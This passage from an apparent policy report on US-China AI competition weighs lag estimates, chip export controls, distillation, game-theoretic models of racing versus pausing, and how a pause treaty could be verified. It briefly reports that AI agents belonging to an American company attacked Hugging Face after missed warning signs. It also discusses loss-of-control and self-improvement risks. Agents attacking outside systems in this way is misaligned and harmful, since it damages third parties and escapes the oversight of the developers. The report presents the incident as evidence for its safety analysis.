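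Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research but still use the American lead to go as slowly as possible without losing to China.

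### How far behind is China?

Most estimates put China between six months and a year behind, but they measure different things. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI research that found an average lag of about seven months. Epoch dates each model by its public release. American companies often use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the true American lead may be longer. ChinaTalk guesses that this adds about two months.

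| Estimate | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, through ChinaTalk | About 7 months | Average lag between publicly released models |
| 80,000 Hours | About 6.5 months | How long ago American models earned the scores that the best Chinese models earn now, across dozens of tests |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus time that American models spend unreleased |
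| Sacks | 6 to 9 months | The judgement of Trump's former AI adviser |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | The judgement of a leading developer |

The first two figures are the most useful, because other people can check them against public test results. But both are averages, and a model that matches an older American one on average can still be much better or worse at the work that matters most for safety. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese models are closest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. That skill matters for both cyberattacks and AI research, so the American lead in the most dangerous area could be shorter than the seven-month average.

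A lead of the same number of months can also mean a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every four months, as Anthropic reported in June, an eight-month lead means the leader's models can do tasks about four times as long. If the doubling time shrank to two months, an eight-month lead would mean tasks about 16 times as long.

None of these estimates puts China ahead, yet many people in Washington believe it is winning or about to win. Qian attributes this belief to six supposed Chinese advantages that are weak evidence of who has the best models. Talent, electricity and data are inputs to AI development, while commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy are results of it.

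Qian's evidence on talent is that 87% of the researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories also pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of compute gives researchers fewer chances to test ideas. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power is of little use to a developer without chips. On data, only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Developers also get a growing share of their progress from later training on specialised material, and China's suppliers of that material are at an early stage. Qian cites an estimate in which this later training rises from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

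Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, takes Chinese electricity and talent more seriously. In *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he told a Senate subcommittee that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. But he said that China lagged meaningfully only in compute. He and Qian agree that chips are holding China back, so their disagreement matters mainly for a long slowdown. Spare electricity can't make up for missing chips within a year or two, but it would be a large advantage if China learned to make enough chips of its own.

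### Would Chinese developers keep going at full speed?

The claim that China would carry on assumes that its progress doesn't depend on American companies. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The developers can copy American models and methods, and they can buy training material months after American companies do, for much less than it first cost. A developer that only copied could never overtake the company it copied.

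Chinese companies do much more than copy. DeepSeek, for example, is known for getting strong results from relatively few chips. The best estimate of how much Chinese companies rely on American work comes from the Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting chips the Chinese ones rent abroad. The institute estimated from past increases in capabilities with compute that this difference should put China about 13 months behind. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's published distillation experiments to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months.

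The calculation also gives a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead expected before any copying. If American laboratories gave up half of the compute they use to develop new models, that lead would shrink by about three months, leaving them about ten months ahead.

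Companies could also keep developing models but release them later. If copying and similar methods save Chinese developers six months, holding each new American model for an extra six months would roughly cancel that gain. ChinaTalk points out that American capabilities would keep growing inside the companies, so this isn't pacing. The delay would give companies longer to test a product, but it wouldn't protect anyone from accidents with models in internal use, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

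ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China more safely than most people assume. That is plausible for a modest slowdown, but the evidence is much weaker for a long one, because copying helps a follower less as it catches up. Once Chinese developers had learned what they could from existing American models, they would be working on their own with a growing supply of chips. Nobody has measured how much they would slow down at that point, so the three-quarters speed in the example above is an assumption.

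### The case for export controls

Amodei's answer depends on extending the US lead. He wants governments to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China and crack down on smuggling, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he supports limits on chip-making equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

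Chips are the most promising target because China struggles to make good ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and it can't legally sell them to China. AI chips also need very fast memory, and Chinese factories don't make enough of it. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chhabra's figures from December 2025 imply an even larger difference, so the ratio is uncertain.

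Chinese laboratories have more compute than Chinese factories could supply because they use American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these to provide about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Companies get them in several ways:

- They buy chips that the rules allow. In 2026 this included more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, of a kind people normally use for games and design, that fall just below the export limits.
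- They obtain smuggled chips. One network put a made-up brand's labels on Nvidia chips and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.
- They rent chips in other countries, which American rules permit. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, so that they could train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

Renting is the largest of these channels, and a ban on it would need cooperation from countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. There is some evidence that enforcement works. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

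Controls could lengthen the American lead by roughly five months at most. If China lost all of its American chips, and with them two thirds of its compute, the American advantage in compute would grow from 16-fold to about 48-fold. At a little over three months per doubling, that is a lead of about 18 months, compared with 13 today, before accounting for any copying. In practice the gain would be smaller and slower, because the United States can't take back chips that China already has. Perfect controls would therefore allow the slowdown of a year or two that Amodei wants, but not the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

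Stopping distillation could add up to about six months to today's lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic wanted tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. American companies have since made copying harder. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the amount of data that copiers obtain by 90% to 99%.

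That success may not last. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some sellers also offer their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning gives little protection in agentic coding, because customers can still see each action the model takes on their computers. A copier can test the resulting code and train on what works.

Blocking distillation would also weaken the argument that China would slow down when America does. If Chinese companies can no longer copy American models, they fall further behind at once, but a later slowdown in new American models would hold them back less. Supporters of pacing therefore shouldn't simply add together the months of lead they expect from each effect.

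### The case against export controls

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the controls could backfire over a longer period because they encourage China to build its own chip industry and move its supply chains beyond American reach. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that the policy depends on AI transforming national power within a few years. If that takes a decade or more, the United States will have given up much of its influence over Chinese chip supplies before the contest is decided.

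Nvidia and Sacks similarly argue that selling China more chips would keep its developers reliant on American technology. But when the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. That suggests China will pursue independence whether or not the United States sells it chips, which weakens the case for selling them.

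Both sides of this dispute have a financial interest in it. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell to China, and Anthropic would benefit if its cheaper Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Ding doubts that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books is well placed to complain about copying. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's record, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless or that the estimate of its size is wrong.

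China can also retaliate. It supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and many components for American data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" for this reason. By mid-September the Trump administration had held back from harsher action against smuggling in Southeast Asia, and from sanctions on companies it accused of distillation. Trump's argument against a slowdown, that every month of the lead is valuable, is inconsistent with his willingness to sell China chips that would shorten it.

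Finally, the controls may make it harder to cooperate with China on safety. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) illustrates how critics in China received Amodei's proposals. Ding adds that the two countries might one day want to verify an agreement using devices built into AI chips, and that China would be less likely to accept such chips from a country that had spent years denying it AI chips.

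The case for export controls is strongest if dangerous AI is likely within about five years, because China probably can't replace American chips that quickly. If it is likely to come much later, the drawbacks Ding describes matter more. Either way, the controls delay China but don't make anyone use the extra time for safety. American companies already lead by at least six months and have used very little of that time to slow down.

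### How harmful would second place be?

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. The first, quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), is that projects linked to the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". The second is that even if those projects avoided an accident, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

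The events of July weakened the first reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, which had missed several warning signs. Chinese developers may well be less careful, but American ones haven't shown that they can prevent such failures. If misaligned AI is the main danger, how well the developer can control it matters more than which country builds it.

The second reason depends on how quickly a better model becomes military power. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper describing two possible outcomes in 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which China is level with it. Anthropic claimed that a government could field a new military capability in weeks. Ding disputes this in ChinAI. He has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, and found that they spread through economies and armies over decades. Electricity changed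 armed forces mostly through better communications, transport and logistics, not through spectacular weapons. He also argues that China is slower than the United States at adopting new technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong suppliers such as Alibaba.

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, makes the related objection that a slightly better language model doesn't provide the minerals, factories, engineers and trained soldiers that a drone needs. He wants anyone who warns about a Chinese lead to name a specific capability, such as a cyberattack that American systems couldn't detect or recover from, and to explain why the United States couldn't counter it. He thinks Amodei has asserted the danger without doing either.

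These are good objections to the idea that a few months' lead in general capability would decide a war. Cyberattacks are an exception, because software can reach its targets without new factories or trained soldiers. Chinese rules may require companies to report software weaknesses to the government, which could give officials early access to any that a powerful model found. Ding accepts that Anthropic has a point here, though he says the rules are ambiguous and isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

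Recursive self-improvement would be a more serious problem for Ding's argument. If one country's AI could quickly produce much better AI, a short lead might become permanent, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide. A reader of his newsletter made this criticism. Ding mentions the possibility and replies that even OpenAI's experiment in building software entirely with AI required its engineers to reorganise their work and spend their Fridays cleaning up bad code. That was a small experiment with the models of its time, so it is weak evidence about an AI that needs no human help.

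However, the possibility of a permanent lead doesn't clearly favour racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one country could win, and it might not be the United States. A race could also start a war, or end with both countries losing control of the AI. More powerful technology increases both the potential gains from being first and the potential losses from carelessness.

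### Does talk of a race create one?

For years, American companies have used competition with China as an argument against regulation. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of a California AI safety bill warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an enormous AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

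Transformer also names Amodei as an important promoter of the race story. In 2024 he proposed that a group of allied countries build powerful AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and use their advantage to press authoritarian governments to become democracies. Trump uses much the same premise against him in objecting to pacing.

The Chinese government may not be in the race to AGI that Americans describe. Its main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues find that China doesn't yet appear determined to build superintelligence.

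This evidence weakens the objection less than it first seems to. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and companies can reach dangerous capabilities through ordinary competition without a national plan. A Chinese company doesn't need to be racing to overtake an American one that has slowed down. But the evidence does weaken the assumption that Beijing would respond to an American slowdown by putting all its resources into taking the lead.

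That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe what Americans say about AI. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A large American lead could therefore make the United States less safe, even though Amodei wants one for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or planes, so each side could misjudge the other's strength.

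Talk of a race has already made things harder for some people in China who want more caution. In the summer of 2025, as experts met at a conference in Shanghai, the American government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made it very hard to argue for safety rules at home. This is one person's account, but it is plausible, since American opponents of regulation use Chinese ambitions in the same way.

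Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse for avoiding limits on AI. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could slow down, nobody gave her a clear answer. Amodei doesn't give one either, since he wants the lead to be as large as possible, and that goal sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

Governments could set a figure for the lead they need before slowing down. If China kept going at full speed, a government that wanted to delay for six months and still be four months ahead would need to start with a ten-month lead. ChinaTalk estimates the present lead at about nine months. A government might reasonably want a bigger margin, but it would have to say how much bigger, and officials could then no longer cite every new Chinese model as a reason to wait.

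## Could the United States and China slow down together?

If China slowed down at the same rate as the United States, American companies could spend more time on safety without losing their lead. This joint slowdown is the third step of Amodei's plan. It can work only if each country prefers it to a race and can detect cheating by the other in time.

### Would each country choose to slow down?

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning alone is worth 10 to a country, and losing costs it 10. If both race, each has an even chance, so these gains and losses cancel out on average. Any race could also end in a catastrophe that harms both countries. Let *k* be the loss each should expect from that, meaning the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by how bad it would be. A country's payoffs are then:

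| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −10 − k |
| It races | 10 − k | −k |

At *k* = 4, a country whose rival pauses gets 6 by racing and 0 by pausing. If the rival races, the country gets −4 by racing and −14 by pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get −4 each, although a joint pause would give each of them 0. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among the AI companies.

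At *k* = 12, a country that races while its rival pauses gets −2, so it should pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival races, the country gets −12 by racing and −22 by pausing. A joint pause and a joint race are now both stable, because neither country would gain by changing course alone.

Which of them happens depends on trust. When *k* is above 10, a country should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will also pause is greater than 10 ÷ *k*. This threshold falls as both countries' fear of a catastrophe grows, from about 83% at *k* = 12 to 50% at *k* = 20 and 25% at *k* = 40.

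But however large *k* is, a country that is certain its rival will race should race too, because in the game a catastrophe is as likely with one racer as with two. A country that stops alone gives up the prize without reducing the danger. If *k* were 12 and a second racer added more than another 10 to each country's expected loss, each would do better to pause whatever the other did.

### A more detailed game

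*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a game in which the danger depends on how carefully the winner works. A country that pauses takes every safety precaution and loses some speed. If it still reaches superintelligence first, there is no catastrophe. A country that races is more likely to get there first, but if it does, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. The 15% is the paper's own estimate. The surveys it cites give figures from about 5% for human extinction to 31% for any bad or extremely bad outcome.

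Four things determine what each country should do:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where a safe win by the rival is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win, which counts as 1. At *C* = 5, losing control is five times as bad as winning safely is good.
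- Technological uncertainty is doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. The greater it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

These values determine which of four situations the countries are in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, as they were at *k* = 12. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races to try to overtake it.

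Suppose two equally capable countries are competing, the winner takes everything, and there is little technological uncertainty. If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time. Racing is worth about 0.57 at *C* = 1, so a country does better by breaking the pause. At *C* = 2 racing is worth only about 0.45, so keeping the pause is better.

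The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give these results for equally capable countries:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if *C* is | Trust decides if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

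A pause therefore becomes more attractive when leaders fear losing control more, when coming second is less harmful, or when nobody is sure how to win. Sinha points out in The New Indian Express that American leaders have been talking as if the winner's advantage were as large as it could be. Trump, for example, has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." If they believe this, an agreement is harder to reach than it needs to be, because Ding and others have good reasons to doubt that a short lead would decide everything.

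A clear lead gives the two countries different incentives. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both were careful, and the other values are those in the first row of the table. Once *C* is above about 1.4, the leader should pause even if the follower races. But the follower should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because skimping on safety is its only real chance of winning. Between those values, the countries are in Subversion.

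Sinha thinks this describes Amodei's September essay, which assumes that China won't stop and tries to hold it back with export controls. He argues that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support him, because the value of *C* at which the follower becomes willing to pause rises from 1.6 to about 4.2 as the lead grows. Export controls may give the United States more time, but in this game they make China less willing to join a pause. Evidence that AI is dangerous would make it more willing. Sinha complains that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

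However, a clear lead can help an agreement by lowering the value of *C* above which both countries pause without needing any trust. In the same example, that value is 3.6, compared with 8.9 for two equally capable countries.

These results are hard to apply mainly because leaders act on what they believe about the danger. If Trump thinks the alarm is a hoax, his *C* is close to zero, whatever the true figure. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the risk more seriously, and cite opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 declaration at the Bletchley Park summit and the new AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence is Western, and all of it predates Trump's remarks. The researchers say very little about how Chinese leaders see the risk, although a joint pause depends just as much on those leaders.

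The game is also simpler than the real situation. It has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Each country chooses once, as if it were a single person, and the race ends when one of them builds superintelligence. The game assumes that a country can make superintelligence completely safe by pausing, which Soares and others who want a long ban would dispute. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper is good evidence that self-interest doesn't always lead to a race, but it can't show which of the four situations the United States and China are in.

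### What could inspectors check?

In the Trust situation, a country will pause if it is confident that the other is pausing too. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, but some parts of AI development are much easier to check than others.

| What to check | How another country could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Follow them from the few factories that make them | Smuggling |
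| Existing AI chips | Compulsory declarations, supply records, intelligence work | Owners may hide some |
| Large data centres | Electricity use, surprise inspections | A country could build secret ones |
| Large training runs | Inspectors on site or, eventually, devices built into the chips | Training and ordinary use look alike from outside |
| Better algorithms | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, intelligence work | Small teams can do the work with little equipment |
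| The rate of self-improvement | No established method | Developers themselves disagree about how to measure it |

Chips are the best place for inspectors to start, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. Inspectors who know how many chips a developer has and how long they ran can estimate the size of a training run, usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Training a large model takes more than 10²⁴ FLOPs.

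Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Sinha observes that a centre training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have ongoing physical access to the chips. Devices that report a chip's activity remotely are still at an early stage, and an owner could probably defeat them if inspectors didn't know where the chip was.

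Better algorithms are harder to deal with, because they weaken every limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could use about 10²² FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Inspectors would then have to look for data centres a hundredth of the size. Eventually they would have to monitor consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

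That estimate is an average, and a single discovery can reduce the computation needed by much more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If one country made a similar discovery during a pause and kept it secret, the other might have no warning that the limits had stopped working.

### Why an agreement may run out of time

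The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement that would depend on inspections like these. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only at sites the inspectors have checked.

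*Agreements Have a Clock* uses Gan's model to examine how long a pause like this could last. In his example, a race at full speed by both countries has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. A joint pause in which both continue their safety research reduces that chance to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36 months. But those figures apply only if all danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability. If the second country continues developing AI after that, the chance of catastrophe following a 24-month pause is still 79%, so the pause would do little good unless the agreement also covered this later period.

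A long pause is more valuable but harder to police. If both countries pause when the follower is six months behind, and the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it catches up in 12 months. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying the leader's methods and the rest from its own research, but copying helps less as the gap closes.

Both countries keep adding chips while they obey the agreement. With compute doubling every six months, as in Gan's earlier examples, the follower's own research would go twice as fast if it started cheating after one year of compliance, and four times as fast after two. More chips don't speed up copying, so the time it needs to catch up would fall more slowly, to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. After two years, the leader would have less than half as long to notice the cheating and respond as it had at the start, even though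 the gap between the two countries' models hadn't changed.

The next step is to work out how much monitoring would deter a cheat. Gan gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 if it cheats and the other country doesn't respond in time
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other country gets ahead

If inspectors detect cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both race. A country that cheats with a 32% chance of being caught has an expected payoff of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no more than it would get by keeping the agreement. Inspectors therefore need a 32% chance of detecting the cheating before that country catches up, rather than near certainty. If it could catch up sooner, they would have to find evidence faster, which costs more.

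| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country can get a payoff of 1.0 by racing, so it won't accept an agreement if monitoring leaves it with less. That limit is reached in month 18.9, when a country that cheats would need only 6.9 months to catch up. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer to race.

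The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also confirm that both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
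| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It can't begin |

The last row matters because Chinese companies could get more chips. If the follower had the leader's compute, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, the follower's own research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress estimated about 6% for the top Chinese laboratories. If that comparison is fair, a real agreement could have less time than the example suggests.

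Gan invented the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so these dates aren't forecasts. When he uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the danger, the agreement can't work for the first six months. A race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat get ahead than restart development, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes the threat believable, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10. With a lower estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe when one country develops AI at full speed, the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement breaks down almost immediately.

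The example also assumes that catching up is valuable in itself. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing until the 36-month pause ended, the follower would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still reach the final level first. Cheating would then matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead for something, such as an attack.

A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard for a government that fears extinction. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the example's prices, this monitoring would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

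The reasoning behind the clock is more reliable than the dates. If compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that breaks a long pause can move faster than one that breaks a short pause, even though the gap between their models looks the same. An agreement could allow for this by requiring faster detection each year or by ending before the time runs out. It could also keep the time from running out by limiting how many chips each country adds. Plan A's five-year pause would need some combination of these measures, or much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

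### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues have written a full treaty text for the global halt they want. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that other powerful countries could join. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the United States and China would also be free to use their own intelligence agencies to check each other, because neither would rely on anyone else's assurances.

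The draft sets two limits on the size of a training run:

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will make models below the limit more capable.

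To enforce these rules, governments would find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues don't think monitoring only new chips would be enough, even if these soon outnumbered the old ones. Hidden chips could make up a small share of the world's supply and still be enough to train a dangerous model.

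The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here. They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Inspectors would interview these researchers, encourage whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

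This is probably the weakest part of the plan. Whistleblowers would have to feel safe reporting their own government to its main rival, and neither country could easily convince the other that its whistleblowers were safe. Interviews would also reveal less as AI did more of the research.

If a country broke the rules openly or refused to join, members would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. They could go further to disrupt a project working towards superintelligence. The draft doesn't require countries to destroy their chips, and Scher and colleagues admit that this makes it easier to leave the agreement and resume development quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Keeping the chips preserves the benefits of today's AI, but as Gan describes, growing supplies of chips leave other countries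 less time to react.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would have other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets, and authoritarian governments could misuse the monitoring. The United States would also give up its lead in exchange for protection from a danger that its president doesn't believe in, so it is not surprising that Scher and colleagues see no political will for the treaty at present. They propose to build up to it in stages, starting with measures that make each country's work more transparent and help the two countries trust each other.

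### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's September essay also approaches cooperation in stages. Sinha describes a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as the third. Amodei considers the higher levels unlikely, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. In his November essay, he welcomed the new incident hotline between the United States and China.

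The first level is easier to agree on because neither country has to give up its place in the race. Each also has its own reasons to stop terrorists from using AI to make a virus, whether or not the other does the same, so cheating would not earn the prize of 10 from the simple game. A speed limit is much harder to agree on, because a country that secretly broke it could gain the advantage each fears the other will gain.

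In Plan A, an international agreement comes before serious regulation at home. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with American rules and then extend them to other countries. That would let the United States test its inspection methods on its own companies before asking China to accept them. It would also show China that the United States was willing to accept limits, though China would have less reason to make concessions if American companies had already slowed down.

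### Does arms control offer a model?

Supporters of an agreement often point out that the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while they were enemies. Three of their agreements are useful comparisons, each for a different part of the AI problem.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because, as Sinha explains, other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs and allow small experiments. But research on algorithms would make a dangerous training run easier to hide, because the run could be smaller each year, whereas underground tests didn't make atmospheric tests any easier to hide. An AI treaty that covered only what inspectors can see would therefore become weaker over time.

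Amodei models his speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The talks, held in the 1970s, led to caps on missiles, which satellites could count. Sinha objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement, which the third level of the ladder requires. He is right about the speed limit, but the comparison with SALT works better for chips and data centres, which inspectors can count. Amodei has conceded that developers might find ways around such limits. Better algorithms, for example, let them do more with the same chips. A limit on chips would still be useful for a few years, and it would also slow Gan's clock.

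The two countries could also turn the speed limit into a waiting period, like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants American law to require. A waiting period is easier to check than a rate because it has a beginning and an end, but somebody still has to see when it begins. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next pretraining run, or will see when it actually starts. Embedded evaluators could solve that problem inside one American company. For an agreement between China and the United States, each country would have to give the same kind of access to the other's inspectors, or to inspectors they both trusted.

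The best precedent for rivals checking each other is the 1987 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention it as evidence that such checks are possible. It shows that hostile governments will open some of their most secret sites if they want an agreement enough.

An AI data centre would be harder to open to inspectors than a missile site, because an inspector with access might learn valuable methods or help someone steal a model. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's calculations leave out this risk. If he included it, the two countries would accept less monitoring, and their agreement would end sooner.

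Nuclear agreements could also survive some cheating. A few hidden missiles wouldn't have stopped the other side from retaliating, so there was usually time to argue about a suspected violation. An American assessment of a later treaty, START, treated having time to respond as a separate requirement from detecting a violation and judging how serious it was. An AI agreement could tolerate small violations too if Ding is right that new technology changes military power slowly, but if a short lead in AI would be decisive, one hidden project might leave no time to respond.

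Governments need to prepare to verify a pause before they want one. Scher and colleagues think that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see AI as a source of military power. The number of chips that inspectors would have to find also grows every year. The United States and China could start declaring and counting their chips while they still disagree about slowing down. Neither would have to stop any research, although both would reveal something about their strength. Without that count, they would begin any later pause by arguing about how many chips each side was hiding.

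## How did Beijing and Chinese state media answer the slowdown call?

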